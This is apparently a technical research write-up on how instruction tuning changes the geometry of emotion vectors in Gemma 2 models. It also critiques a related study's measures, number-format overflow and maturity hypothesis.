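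Grouping the emotions gives a noisier comparison. As in the earlier replication, Hollowell sorted each model's 171 vectors into ten families with k-means. Groupings from different random starts on the same model agree with an average adjusted Rand index of .656 to .717. The nine scores between different models run from .53 to .81, with four below the same-model range, two within it and three above it. The families therefore match about as well between models as between two runs on the same model.

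Hollowell had set .51 as the score below which the families would count as reorganized, and all nine comparisons score above it. The threshold came from an earlier set of 20 runs on base 27B. The later runs on that model would have put it at .54, and the lowest-scoring comparison, between the 2B and 27B base models, would then have failed. All the base and instruct pairs would still have passed.

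Another test is whether one model's arrangement of emotions can predict another's. Hollowell fitted a map between two models on about 136 emotions and used it to predict where the other 35 or so lie in the target model. The map consists of one rotation or reflection and one change of scale for the whole set, so it can't adjust any emotion individually. A prediction succeeds if the nearest of the target's 171 vectors belongs to the right emotion. Across all fifteen pairs of models, with every emotion held out once, only one prediction failed.

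These near-perfect results depend partly on the shared stories. When Hollowell built one model's vectors from 50 topics and the other's from the remaining 50, the success rate fell to between 87% and 92%. But splitting the topics the same way within a single model gave 88% to 92%, so changing the model as well as the topics lowered the rate by almost nothing. The test is also easier than it looks, since word counts from the stories, with no neural network, matched about 88% of the emotions.

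### Tuning changed the arrangement about as much as size did

Hollowell predicted that base and instruct versions of one size would match more closely than models of different sizes. This seems very likely, because an instruct model starts from its base model's weights, whereas a 2B and a 27B model have activation vectors of different lengths.

The prediction failed on all three measures: similarity tables, planes and families. On each one, the three base and instruct pairs fall within the range of the six pairs of models of different sizes.

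A score above .99 between a base model and its instruct version therefore doesn't show that tuning changed the representations unusually little, since models that never shared weights score just as high. Jeong's comparison of unrelated models raised the same problem, but less severely, because Jeong's base and instruct pairs matched better than most pairs from different families. In Gemma 2, starting from the base model's weights doesn't visibly raise the score.

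There are two reasons not to read too much into that. The three sizes share a tokenizer and training data, so they may resemble one another more than a Qwen and a Llama do. All three measures also ignore rotation, so an instruct model scores no higher when its "guilty" vector points in exactly the same direction as its base model's, although inherited weights should help most with matching directions. Hollowell tested only one family, so it is unknown whether heavier post-training by another developer would cause larger changes than a difference in size does.

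### Why .99 here does not beat .95 elsewhere

Jeong's correlations between base and instruct versions run from .918 to .985, and all of Hollowell's scores are higher. The two studies use different measures on different sets of emotions, so the higher scores don't show that the Gemma 2 pairs are more alike.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* orders the measures by how much they ignore. The cosine ignores a change of scale, and Pearson correlation also ignores a constant added to every entry. Spearman correlation, which Jeong uses, requires the weakest relationship between tables. Its value can still be lower than the cosine. In the four-emotion example, the cosine was .994 and the Spearman correlation .943 for the same two models.

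*Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) describes the cosine between tables as a correlation computed without first subtracting the mean. Skipping that step can change the result a lot. Suppose two tables each contain distances with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the distances in one are unrelated to those in the other. Their correlation is 0, but their cosine is 1/(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.990.

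Hollowell's scores don't have this flaw. The tables store cosines instead of distances. The 171 vectors sum to zero, so the cosines average close to zero and subtracting their mean changes little. In a related analysis of how much the tables change from layer to layer, Hollowell computed both measures, and they never differed by more than .00004.

The gap between the two studies must therefore come from the use of ranks and the choice of emotions and texts. The cosine gives large entries more weight. Hollowell reported in the earlier replication that the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of .987 in base 27B, so that pair contributes about a hundred times as much to the score as a pair with a cosine of .1. A list of 171 emotions contains many such near-synonyms, and any competent model of English will place them close together. Jeong's 21 emotions include fewer, and Spearman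 correlation gives as much weight to the order of pairs with middling cosines, where small errors easily change the ranks.

Even on identical data, switching the correlation measure can change the score by more than the differences Hollowell is trying to detect. For the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, Jeong gives a Spearman correlation of .813 and a Pearson correlation of .840. That gap of .027 is three times the distance between Hollowell's lowest score and a perfect match. Changing how the vectors are extracted can alter the score far more. In a separate test using vectors from text the models generated, Jeong varied eight settings, such as the number of samples and the layer, and the correlation fell to about .02 or .03. A fair comparison would apply one measure to both sets of vectors. Hollowell has released the Gemma vectors, so anyone could compute their Spearman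 correlations on an ordinary computer.

### What the registered tests found

The remaining tests check whether tuning changes particular features of the emotion geometry. Two of them repeat the earlier replication's comparison with human ratings of 45 emotions, which psychologists James Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. The valence correlation is between the first axis and the valence ratings, and the arousal correlation is between the second axis and the arousal ratings. The preregistered prediction was that tuning would raise both correlations.

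The table gives the change from base to instruct at each size and the average of the three changes. Changes in shares of variance are in percentage points.

| Measure | 2B | 9B | 27B | Average | Floor | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence correlation | +.054 | +.062 | +.052 | +.056 | .15 | .32 |
| Arousal correlation | −.136 | −.023 | −.089 | −.083 | .15 | .36 |
| Valence axis with arousal ratings | +.032 | +.033 | +.058 | +.041 | .15 | .74 |
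| Arousal axis with valence ratings | −.081 | −.036 | −.147 | −.088 | .15 | .47 |
| Valence axis, share of variance | +0.27 | −0.69 | +0.54 | +0.04 | 1.0 | .58 |
| Arousal axis, share of variance | −0.09 | −0.36 | −0.53 | −0.32 | 1.0 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Third axis, share of variance | −0.20 | +0.38 | +0.29 | +0.15 | 1.0 | .0013 |
| Cosine of nine neighbouring pairs | +.001 | +.000 | +.006 | +.002 | .03 | .017 |
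| Agreement between clustering runs | −.006 | −.040 | −.004 | −.017 | none | .80 |

The valence correlation rose at every size, as Hollowell predicted, but the arousal correlation fell at every size, contrary to the prediction. Neither change reached its noise floor or was statistically significant in the registered test. Hollowell also found no support for the prediction that tuning would raise the arousal correlation more at 27B than at 2B. One of two further measures of how stable the geometry is from layer to layer exceeded its noise floor, but only because of the final layer of base 27B.

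Hollowell grades the change in the arousal axis's share of variance as null because it is smaller than the floor, even though its p-value is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The share fell by 0.32 points, only about a fortieth of its value. With 1,200 stories per emotion, the study can measure shares of variance to within a few hundredths of a point, so it can detect a fall of that size with near certainty. The change in the third axis's share also stays significant after correction for multiple tests, but the rise in the nine neighbouring pairs does not.

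Hollowell set 1.0 point as the smallest difference worth counting because of a discrepancy in Sofroniew and colleagues' reporting. They give the main axes' shares as 26% and 15% in a caption but 27% and 14% in their figures. This discrepancy reflects how precisely they reported the shares, so it can't be used to determine how large a change in emotion geometry has to be before it matters.

### Why "below the floor" does not mean "absent"

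The .15 floor for correlations has a more principled basis, but it rests on a false assumption. Hollowell started from Fisher's formula for the sampling error of a correlation. After the transformation z = artanh(r), a correlation over n items has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For the difference between two independent correlations over 45 emotions, this gives

SE = √(1/42 + 1/42) = .22

Near r = .6, a change of .22 in z corresponds to about .14 in r, which Hollowell rounded up to .15.

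The formula assumes that the two correlations come from separate samples. Here they come from the same 45 emotions with the same ratings, and the two models put most of those emotions in nearly the same places. If the choice of emotions happens to make the base model's correlation too low, it will usually make the instruct model's too low as well, and the difference between them will hardly be affected. If the two errors have the same variance σ² and correlate with each other at c, the variance of the difference is

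2σ²(1 − c)

Fisher's formula in effect sets c to 0. With c at .94, the true standard error would be a quarter of the one it gives. For the tuning comparisons, Hollowell estimates that the floor is six to fifteen times stricter than it would be with the shared emotions taken into account. A floor calculated in the same way but without the false assumption would therefore lie between about .01 and .025, and all four average changes in the table's correlations would exceed it. (The registered p-values contain a second error that works the other way, because the test treats the three sizes as independent.)

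Hollowell checked this with a bootstrap that was not preregistered. Each of its 2,000 rounds draws 45 emotions at random from the rated ones, with replacement, and recomputes every model's correlations on that same draw. The 95% intervals for the average change in four correlations all exclude zero. They run from +.030 to +.091 for the valence correlation, from −.129 to −.045 for the arousal correlation, from +.014 to +.069 for the valence axis with arousal ratings, and from −.139 to −.035 for the arousal axis with valence ratings.

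The intervals also all lie within .15 of zero. So the data indicate that tuning changes these correlations, but by less than .15 on average. The registered verdict of "null" reflects only the small size of the change.

Whether such changes are small depends on what they are compared with. Averaged over the three sizes, the valence correlation rises from .715 in the base models to .771 in the instruct models. Squared, these correlations mean that human ratings account for 51% of the variation along the valence axis in the base models and 59% in the instruct models. The change may also help explain why the 27B base model has a lower correlation (.72) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (.81), since the 27B instruct model reaches .77.

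The result for valence is more secure than the result for arousal. The bootstrap uses only the 45 emotions that Russell and Mehrabian rated, so it doesn't test whether the results hold for the other 126. Hollowell therefore repeated the comparison with two larger sets of ratings, which cover 161 and 126 of the emotions. The change in the valence correlation stayed nearly the same, at +.058 and +.062, but the change in the arousal correlation shrank to −.042 and −.052.

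Tuning can lower the arousal correlation without removing information about arousal. The second and third axes explain similar shares of the variance (13.4% and 11.6% in base 27B), so a slight change in the vectors can move arousal from one to the other. When Hollowell used both axes together to predict the arousal ratings, the correlation was between .725 and .750 in all six models, while the correlation for the second axis alone ranged from .363 to .668. The arousal correlation also depends on the layer. In the 2B base model, it rises from .499 at layer 17 to .656 at layer 18, which is a larger change than tuning produces at any model size.

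The stronger match with valence ratings has no such simple explanation. Hollowell did not steer the models or score their output, so it is unclear whether this or any of the other changes affects what the models write.

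## Could the measurement method produce the agreement, or the one exception to it?

The measurement method probably produces some of the agreement between base and instruct models, and it may produce all of the exception. Both versions of a model read the same stories, and the wording of those stories can generate much of the emotion geometry before any layer of the network runs. The agreement also holds only when both models' vectors are extracted the same way. Jeong found that changing the procedure can leave two similarity tables from the same model almost unrelated. The exception is Gemma 3 1B, the only pair in Jeong's study that doesn't match, and its base model ran in a number format that broke down about halfway through the network.

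### How far the wording of the stories goes

Hollowell gave every Gemma 2 model the same raw text, without a chat template, so the base and instruct versions both received any patterns in that text. One such pattern is that stories about guilt use different words from stories about joy, whatever the topic.

To test how much of the result comes from the words themselves, Hollowell built emotion vectors from each model's token embeddings alone, without running any layers but otherwise following the usual procedure. The table compares these vectors with those from the layer two thirds of the way up. It lists the first axis's correlation with human valence ratings and the second axis's correlation with arousal ratings, with the base model first and the instruct model second.

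| Size | Valence, embeddings | Valence, two-thirds layer | Arousal, embeddings | Arousal, two-thirds layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | .485, .485 | .711, .764 | .125, .128 | .499, .363 |
| 9B | .507, .500 | .715, .777 | .150, .174 | .577, .554 |
| 27B | .479, .479 | .720, .772 | .179, .178 | .668, .578 |

The embeddings already correlate with valence at about .5, and this correlation differs by at most .007 between the base and instruct versions. Because tuning hardly changes the embeddings' contribution, the rise of .05 to .06 in the valence correlation at the later layer must come from the layers themselves. None of the arousal correlations in the embeddings is statistically significant.

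The valence result depends on the cleanup. Without it, the correlation with valence falls to between .03 and .07 in the 2B and 9B models, though it stays at .38 in both 27B models. Hollowell suggests that generic properties of tokens, such as their frequency, dominate the first axis until the cleanup removes them. But the cleanup lowers the correlation with arousal in all six models.

The maps that predict one model's emotion vectors from another's also work on the embeddings. In all thirty directed pairs of models, the predicted vector for each held-out emotion was closest to that emotion's actual vector. The fit is slightly less close than at the later layer, with median cosines between predicted and actual vectors of .943 to .958 instead of .969 to .982.

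A little algebra shows why this success is not surprising. Leaving the cleanup aside, an emotion vector made from embeddings is

v_e = Σ_w [p_e(w) − p(w)] E(w)

Here p_e(w) is the average share of token w in the stories for emotion e, p(w) is the same share averaged over all emotions, and E(w) is the token's embedding. The bracketed terms depend only on the stories, so they are identical for every model. If the embeddings were random and untrained, the cosine between two emotion vectors would be close to the cosine between the two lists of word frequencies, because random projections roughly preserve angles. The error would be about 1/√d in d dimensions, or about .02 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Two untrained models with unrelated random embeddings would therefore produce nearly the same similarity table from these stories.

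Hollowell's bag-of-words baseline, which matches emotions by word counts alone, supports the same conclusion. On separate topics it retrieves 87.7% of emotions in one direction and 88.3% in the other, and deleting the single-word emotion names makes no difference. The maps between models score only slightly higher on the same split, so a high score on this test is little evidence that two networks represent emotions alike.

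### What this leaves for the layers

The full similarity table is a stricter test because it includes how close every emotion is to every other, not just which one is nearest. For the 27B base model, Hollowell reported in the earlier replication that the tables computed from the embeddings and from layer 31 have a cosine of .882. By the conversion used for the Gemma 2 comparisons, they differ by 49%, whereas the tables of different models differ by 8% to 13% at their two-thirds layers.

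So the layers rearrange the emotions considerably. The base and instruct versions start from nearly the same embeddings and finish with tables that score above .99, which means their layers must make nearly the same changes. The wording of the stories can't easily explain that part of the agreement. Networks with random weights in every layer would be a good control, because they would show how much of the rearrangement any stack of layers produces on these stories.

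The layers produce most of the arousal axis, raising its correlation with human ratings by .24 to .49, from a level indistinguishable from zero. They raise the valence correlation by .21 to .29, but Hollowell didn't measure whether they strengthen the valence direction already in the embeddings or create another that tracks the same ratings.

Jeong's results depend less on the embeddings than Hollowell's do. Jeong reads the activation at the last token of a passage, and that token's embedding contains almost no information about the emotion of the text before it. Hollowell points out that Zhang and Zhong's classifiers performed at chance on last-token embeddings. The layers must therefore carry information about the emotion to that position. But they could do this just by combining the earlier words, in which case the vocabulary of the passages would still affect the result.

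Claude also wrote all of Hollowell's stories, so the geometry might be peculiar to Claude's fiction. Hollowell checked this for the 27B base model on 723 documents (about 830,000 tokens) from public text and chat collections, each of which strongly activates at least one emotion vector. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell correlated the two vectors' readings across those tokens. The resulting table of correlations agrees with the similarity table from the stories at .907, and at .895 after adjustment for each document's average level.

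Geometry partly guarantees that agreement, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. On any text, the readings of two vectors v_i and v_j have covariance v_iᵀCv_j, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between the readings would equal the cosine between the vectors, whatever the text was about. Extracting a second set of vectors from stories by another writer would be a better test.

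### How much a change of procedure matters

Jeong examined the extraction procedure in the instruct versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the study's main procedure, a model reads prepared passages. In the alternative, from an earlier paper by Jeong, the model writes its own stories of up to 256 tokens, ten from each of five templates per emotion. The vectors then come from the token halfway through each story, at the model's middle layer, with the average over neutral stories subtracted.

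Each number below is the Spearman correlation between two similarity tables from the same model.

| What changes | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or generating stories | .091 | .355 |
| Eight settings within generation | .019 | .033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit precision within generation | .215 | .527 |

The base and instruct versions of these two models correlate at .985 and .950 when both versions read passages. Changing the procedure therefore alters the measured arrangement far more than post-training does.

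Jeong calls the first row a clean test of reading against generating, but the two procedures also differ in layer, token position, chat formatting and the average that they subtract. The last of these could rearrange a table on its own. Let c be the average over all emotions minus the average over neutral stories. Subtracting the neutral average turns each vector v_i into v_i + c, and the dot product of two vectors becomes

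(v_i + c)·(v_j + c) = v_i·v_j + c·v_i + c·v_j + c·c

The final term is the same for every pair, but the two before it vary. They raise all the entries for an emotion whose vector points along c and lower all the entries for one whose vector points away from it. If c is long compared with the emotion vectors, these two terms can determine most of the ranking.

In the second row, Jeong changed eight settings together: the number of prompts, the number of samples, random or deterministic choice of tokens, maximum length, token position, layer, chat formatting and the subtracted average. The comparison therefore can't show which of them matters. Much of the disagreement could also be noise. One configuration uses a single prompt and a single sample. The other always picks the most probable next token, so ten stories from one template should be identical, and the fifty samples for an emotion may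 contain only five different stories. Repeating each configuration with new prompts would show how consistent its results are.

The precision comparison has a different flaw. Storing a model in 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 16-bit floating-point numbers (fp16) rounds its values much more coarsely. During generation, a rounding error can change one token, and the two runs then produce different stories. The correlations of .215 and .527 therefore combine the effect of rounding with the effect of different text.

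Numerical precision matters very little when the text stays fixed, at least between the 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point formats that Hollowell compared. That comparison doesn't show how 8-bit storage would affect a model reading fixed passages.

Jeong's paper also labels the run with the changed settings inconsistently. The text describes it as an 8-bit run identical to the one in the precision comparison, but a figure caption describes it as 16-bit. Only the caption fits the results, because identical runs would have made the second and third rows of the table equal.

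Some choices are harmless. Hollowell's map from the 2B base model to the 27B base model retrieves 99.4% of held-out emotions without the cleanup and 100% with it. It still retrieves 96.5% with the two leading axes removed, so the correspondence doesn't depend on valence and arousal alone.

The high agreement between base and instruct versions was therefore measured within one protocol at a time, with both versions given the same text, precision and method of computing vectors. Jeong applied the generation procedures only to instruct models, so it is unknown whether a base model and its instruct version would agree if each wrote its own stories. A low correlation in such a test would be hard to interpret, since the two would write quite different stories from the same prompt.

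### Gemma 3 1B and the maturity hypothesis

Gemma 3 1B is the smallest model in Jeong's study and the only one whose base and instruct tables clearly disagree, with a correlation of .190. Anisotropy also falls from .997 to .982, the standard deviation of the cosines halves from .333 to .165, and the layer with the lowest average cosine moves from 9 to 15, out of 26. Steering the base model with an emotion vector produced empty output at low strength and repeated single words at higher strength, while the instruct model wrote coherent emotional text until the strength became extreme.

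Jeong hypothesizes that RLHF reorganizes only those emotion representations that pretraining has left unformed. On this account, the other five base models already had an organized geometry, which post-training did not reorganize, whereas Gemma 3 1B acquired most of its geometry during post-training. The hypothesis predicts large changes in other very small models and small changes in mature ones, however much post-training they receive. Jeong states that it rests on a single case.

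The hypothesis also draws on a trend across all twelve models, in which anisotropy falls as parameter count rises (rank correlation −.82). Jeong treats Gemma 3 1B as the immature end of this gradient. But the twelve models are six pairs, so they provide only six independent points, and each size comes from a different family or release. These data can't separate the effect of size from differences between developers' practices.

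The correlation of .190 is poor evidence that tuning reorganized anything. The base model's table correlates with all eleven others at between .17 and .25, so it differs from its own instruct version about as much as it differs from Mistral. Something sets the base model's table apart from every other table in the study, and comparing it with the instruct version can't show what. The other tables mostly resemble one another, so any odd table, noisy or not, would correlate about equally with all of them. The narrow range of these correlations is therefore not a sign of numerical noise, contrary to Jeong's interpretation.

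The standard deviation of the cosines doesn't fit Jeong's account either. In the methods section, Jeong defines an immature representation as one with high anisotropy and a low spread of cosines, because the model hardly distinguishes the emotions, and gives the Gemma base model as the example. Yet that model has the highest spread in the study, more than two and a half times that of any model outside its family. By Jeong's definition, the drop in spread from .333 in the base model to .165 in the instruct model would make the instruct model less mature.

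The base model's high spread may instead mean that a few directions dominate its emotion vectors. Cosines between random vectors in k dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√k, so the base model's .333 corresponds to nine dimensions, while the mature models' .093 to .130 corresponds to about 60 or more. These figures are only a rough guide, because real similarities between emotions also widen the spread.

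### Is anisotropy the problem?

Jeong blames the base model's anisotropy and recommends treating similarity scores as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about .95 in either model. High anisotropy needn't harm emotion vectors by itself, because subtracting the overall mean removes whatever all the activations share. It becomes a problem if what remains is too small to measure accurately.

Treating every activation as a shared part plus an individual part at right angles to it gives a rough estimate of the effect of rounding. Anisotropy is then the shared part's fraction of the squared length. At the base model's anisotropy of .997, the individual part makes up .003 of the squared length, so its length is √.003, or 5.5% of the whole. At .982 it is 13%. Rounding to fp16 changes a number by at most about .05%, roughly a hundredth of the base model's individual part. The damage could be several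 times greater, because errors accumulate from layer to layer and emotion accounts for only some of the individual part, but ordinary rounding still looks too small to scramble a whole table.

The instruct model's results are a further reason to doubt the .95 threshold. The model's anisotropy of .982 is also above the threshold, yet its table correlates with those of the five mature instruct models at .527 to .625. These correlations are lower than the ones among those five models, but much higher than noise would produce.

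A few very large coordinates could explain both the anisotropy and the spread. If one coordinate is huge in every activation, all activations point nearly the same way. Subtracting the mean removes the coordinate's average value but not its variation from passage to passage, which can dominate the emotion vectors even if it is unrelated to emotion. Hollowell mentions a coordinate with massive activations in Gemma 2 27B.

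Hollowell's procedure includes a cleanup step that can remove such directions, and Jeong's has no such step. In the embeddings of the smaller Gemma 2 models, the first axis had almost no relation to valence until Hollowell removed three components, after which the correlation was about .5. If Gemma 3 1B has a similar problem in its residual stream, these directions could be hiding an ordinary emotion geometry.

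### Why rescaling the table doesn't help

Jeong first tried to correct for anisotropy by adjusting each finished table. The adjustment subtracts a baseline a, which depends on the model's anisotropy, from every entry T and divides by the table's standard deviation b:

T′ = (T − a)/b

This can't change the correlation between two models. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number leaves the entries in the same order, so the Spearman correlation stays the same. The Pearson correlation is the covariance of two tables divided by the product of their standard deviations. Rescaling the tables by b₁ and b₂ divides the covariance by b₁b₂ and the product of the standard deviations by b₁b₂ as well, so the factor cancels:

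[cov(T₁, T₂)/(b₁b₂)] / [(s₁/b₁)(s₂/b₂)] = cov(T₁, T₂)/(s₁s₂)

Jeong noticed this and reported the uncorrected values. No correction of this kind would have changed the base model's correlations of about .2.

A useful correction has to come before the cosines are computed. Removing a dominant direction from the emotion vectors changes their lengths and dot products by a different amount for each pair, so it can reorder the table. Jeong mentions this approach but didn't try it on Gemma 3 1B.

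### A number format that ran out of room

The base model's activations became NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result) from about layer 12 onward. Jeong had run all twelve models in fp16, which can't represent numbers above 65,504. A larger value overflows to infinity, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN. The bfloat16 format (bf16) also has 16 bits but uses more of them for range and fewer for precision, so it can represent numbers about as large as 32-bit formats can.

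Such a breakdown can occur even when the representation is well formed. Hollowell got NaNs at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B base in fp16 too, but after switching to bf16, the same model produced the geometry that closely resembles Claude's. Its activations have an average length of about 19,400 at that layer and 42,900 at the last one, which leaves little headroom in fp16 for unusually large values.

The breakdown also undermines the reported move from layer 9 to layer 15. Jeong chose the layer with the lowest average cosine, and the base model had no valid values at layer 15, so the procedure could not have selected that layer for it, however well the layer separated the emotions. The correlation of .190 is therefore between the base model at 35% of its depth and the instruct model at 58%, a far wider gap than in any of Jeong's other pairs. The breakdown may also have impaired steering, because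 everything added at layer 9 has to pass through the layers where the format failed.

The instruct model did give usable values at layer 15 in the same format, so post-training evidently changed something, though perhaps only the size of the activations.

Other small models offer little support for the hypothesis. Gemma 2 2B, which Hollowell ran in bf16, shows no similar break. The base model's first axis already tracks valence and accounts for 31.6% of the variance, against 31.9% in the instruct model, and the two similarity tables nearly match. But Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B, belongs to an earlier generation and was trained to imitate a larger model, so its results don't establish what happens at 1 billion parameters. Closer to that size, Zhang and Zhong's classifiers identified emotions far above chance in the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, and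 tuning changed their accuracy on bare text by less than two points. Models this small evidently can distinguish emotions before post-training, though classifier accuracy doesn't measure the geometry of their representations.

Jeong proposes running the Gemma base model again in bf16 or 32-bit precision (fp32). A model with a billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes in fp32, so the rerun needs little memory. The most informative version would compare base and instruct at every layer, with and without the dominant directions. If the two tables agree at layer 15 once the NaNs are gone, the exception was an artifact of layer selection. If they agree only after the dominant directions are removed, a few large coordinates had hidden a geometry that was already present after pretraining. If the base model still matches nothing at any layer, the maturity hypothesis would have one sound case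 supporting it, and the next step would be to look for a second among other base models of about a billion parameters.

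## Which emotions and which layers does tuning move?

In Gemma 2, tuning moves regretful, guilty and remorseful further than nearly all other emotions at every model size. It also changes the emotion geometry slightly more in the last third of the network than in the first. Hollowell found both patterns in exploratory analyses outside the preregistration, and nobody has explained either.

### How far each emotion moves

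Hollowell measures displacement in the plane of the valence and arousal axes. Each emotion has a position in the base model's plane and another in the plane of the instruct model of the same size. Procrustes alignment rotates one set of positions onto the other, and an emotion's displacement is the remaining distance between its two positions.

Of 171 emotions, regretful ranks in the top five at all three sizes, guilty in the top six and remorseful in the top thirteen. Vindictive, vengeful and spiteful take the first three places at 27B but not at 2B or 9B. The family that contains compassionate, grateful, kind and loving does not rank first at any size. The full rankings at 2B and 27B have a Spearman correlation of .81, so tuning moves largely the same emotions in the 2B model as in the 27B model, which is more than ten times its size.

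The preregistration called for a noise reference for displacement, but Hollowell didn't measure one. Instead, Hollowell redrew the neutral dialogues used in the cleanup 1,000 times and recomputed the rankings. At 27B, vindictive, vengeful and spiteful each stay in the top ten in at least 99.9% of redraws, so their lead doesn't depend on which neutral dialogues were drawn. The result is weaker at the smaller sizes, where vindictive and vengeful reach the top ten in 42% to 66% of redraws, and spiteful does so in 17% at 2B and 7% at 9B. Every redraw uses the same stories, so a different sample of stories might still change the order.

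Emotions on the border between two families might move more than others just because their positions are less settled. To check this, Hollowell calculated the share of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours that belong to its own family. This share is .85 to .88 for the three guilt-related emotions and .60 to .70 for the vindictive ones, while the average over all emotions is .71 to .76 in the six models. So the guilt-related emotions are well inside their family, but the vindictive ones are closer to a border.

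### Two other ways to get the same ranking

The agreement between sizes doesn't establish that tuning is the reason these emotions rank high. If the guilt stories are unusually varied, or if the position of guilt generally varies between models, then guilty would move a long way between any two models. One could test this by ranking the emotions by their displacement between models of different sizes, such as the 2B and 27B base models. If regretful and guilty also rank highest there, their high rank has little to do with tuning. Hollowell has released the displacements for six such pairs, so the test needs no new extraction.

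The choice of axes could also produce the ranking. The arousal axis and the third axis are nearly tied in variance, so a slight change in the vectors can turn one towards the other. Suppose tuning tilts the arousal axis by an angle θ towards the third axis. An emotion at position y on the arousal axis and z on the third axis then gets the new arousal position

y′ = y cos θ + z sin θ

With a tilt of 12 degrees, the coordinate y becomes .98y + .21z, where z is the emotion's position on the third axis. Each emotion shifts by about a fifth of z, although its vector has hardly changed. If the same emotions lie far out on the third axis at every model size, they will also top the displacement ranking at every size. Procrustes alignment can't undo the tilt because it rotates the positions only within the plane, so Hollowell's finding that the best-fitting rotation is never more than 2.2 degrees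 doesn't rule out a tilt.

Very little has to change for the axis to tilt this far. If λ₂ and λ₃ are the shares of variance on the two axes, and c is the covariance that tuning introduces between positions on them, then

tan 2θ = 2c / (λ₂ − λ₃)

In the 27B base model the shares are 13.4 and 11.6 points, so a covariance of 0.4 points is enough for 12 degrees.

The arousal results suggest that the second and third axes are tilted in the instruct model relative to the base model. In the 27B base model, the second axis correlates with human arousal ratings at .668, and the second and third axes together correlate with them at .746. In the instruct model, the second axis's correlation falls to .578, while the joint correlation stays between .725 and .750. If the two axes' correlations are treated as perpendicular components, this change corresponds to a tilt of roughly 11 to 13 degrees. The estimate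 is crude because it rests on the 45 rated emotions. Aligning the complete emotion vectors, instead of two coordinates of each, would remove the effect of the tilt and show whether "guilty" and "regretful" still move furthest.

### What predicts displacement?

Guilt and regret are self-conscious moral emotions, in which people judge their own conduct. To test whether tuning moves such emotions in particular, Hollowell fixed a list of eight in advance: ashamed, guilty, embarrassed, humiliated, proud, remorseful, regretful and self-critical. Hollowell then used a regression over 137 emotions at all three model sizes to estimate whether the listed emotions moved further than others, after allowing for five other properties. The regression left out self-critical because it had no human rating.

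The regression detected no effect (β = +0.25, p = .81), but with only seven emotions on the list, the standard error is 1.03 and the 95% interval runs from about −1.8 to +2.3. That interval includes effects, in either direction, more than seven times as large as that of a one-standard-deviation rise in arousal. The test therefore neither supports the explanation nor gives much evidence against it. Three of the seven are the guilt-related emotions near the top of the ranking, so the small coefficient suggests that the other four moved less.

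Emotions with higher arousal tended to move further (β = +0.24, p = .005), as did those whose vectors were more readable in the first layer (p = .014). Hollowell measures readability by multiplying an emotion's vector by the model's output matrix, which scores each of 256,000 tokens, and then finding where the emotion's own word ranks.

The whole regression, however, accounts for only 11% of the variance in displacement. When Hollowell fitted a model with arousal and readability at 2B and used it to predict the ranking at 27B, the correlation was only .292, while reusing the 2B ranking gives .790 for the same 137 emotions. These two properties therefore capture only a small part of what makes the ranking consistent across sizes.

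### Where in the network the geometry changes

The displacements were measured at a single layer, about two thirds of the way up the network. Hollowell also correlated the base and instruct similarity tables at every layer and subtracted each correlation from 1 to measure disagreement. The table shows the average disagreement for each third of the layers.

| Model size | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
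|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | .0042 | .0055 | .0075 |
| 9B | .0034 | .0055 | .0073 |
| 27B | .0100 | .0142 | .0213 |
| 27B without the last two layers | .0100 | .0142 | .0043 |

The disagreement rises from each third of the network to the next at every size. At 2B and 9B the rise is small, and the two tables still correlate at more than .99 on average in the late third. At 27B, the late rise comes entirely from the last two of the 46 layers. The disagreement is .0056 at layer 43, .0882 at layer 44 and .1755 at layer 45 (counting from 0). Without those last two layers, the late third would have the smallest disagreement of the three.

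Sofroniew and colleagues reported that post-training changed Claude Sonnet 4.5 more in middle-to-late layers than in early ones. They measured how strongly emotion vectors are active, so their result resembles Hollowell's only loosely. Studies of other representations disagree about where tuning has the most effect. *Layer by Layer* (2024), which examined models tuned on many tasks at once, found the largest changes in the middle layers.

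How closely the base and instruct versions match also depends on the input text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared the two versions of Gemma 2 9B on web text and on IFEval, a benchmark of prompts with explicit instructions. Corresponding layers had similar activations on web text, but the later layers differed on the IFEval prompts. Hollowell used plain stories, so the late-layer disagreement at 9B could be larger in the kind of conversations that developers tune models for. Nobody has compared emotion geometry in the two versions on such conversations.

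### The final layers of the 27B base model

The 27B base and instruct models disagree strongly in the last layers, mainly because the base model's geometry there differs from the geometry of its own earlier layers. Hollowell took seven layers from the second half of each network and correlated their similarity tables with one another. The average correlation is .949 in the 27B base model and between .992 and .993 in the other five models. Dropping layer 45, the last of the seven, raises the base model's average to .994. These averages imply that layer 45's table correlates with the other six at only about .84. This difference is also why one registered stability measure exceeded its floor.

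Hollowell extracted the vectors again from two new samples of stories and found the departure at layer 45 both times. The two new tables for that layer correlate at only .895, so it is unusually sensitive to the choice of stories. Its correlation with earlier layers is lower still, at .84, and comes from the full set of stories, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The change is gradual and spreads over many coordinates. The correlation between each layer's table and the previous layer's is .997 at layer 43, .909 at layer 44 and .980 at layer 45. One coordinate with very large activations accounts for 13.8% of the change, but excluding it makes the tables agree even less. In the base model, the first axis also loses much of its correlation with human valence ratings, which falls by .24 between layers 43 and 45, whereas in the instruct model this correlation never declines.

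Output specialization, a common explanation for changes near the end of a network, doesn't by itself explain why only one of the six models changes so much there. The idea is that the final layers, which turn the residual stream into scores for the next token, may overwrite information that doesn't help with this. For example, a story's sadness doesn't help when the next word would be "the" in any mood. But all six models have to produce these scores. Both 27B models also show their largest single drop in activation length at the same late transition, yet the instruct model's emotion geometry mostly survives it.

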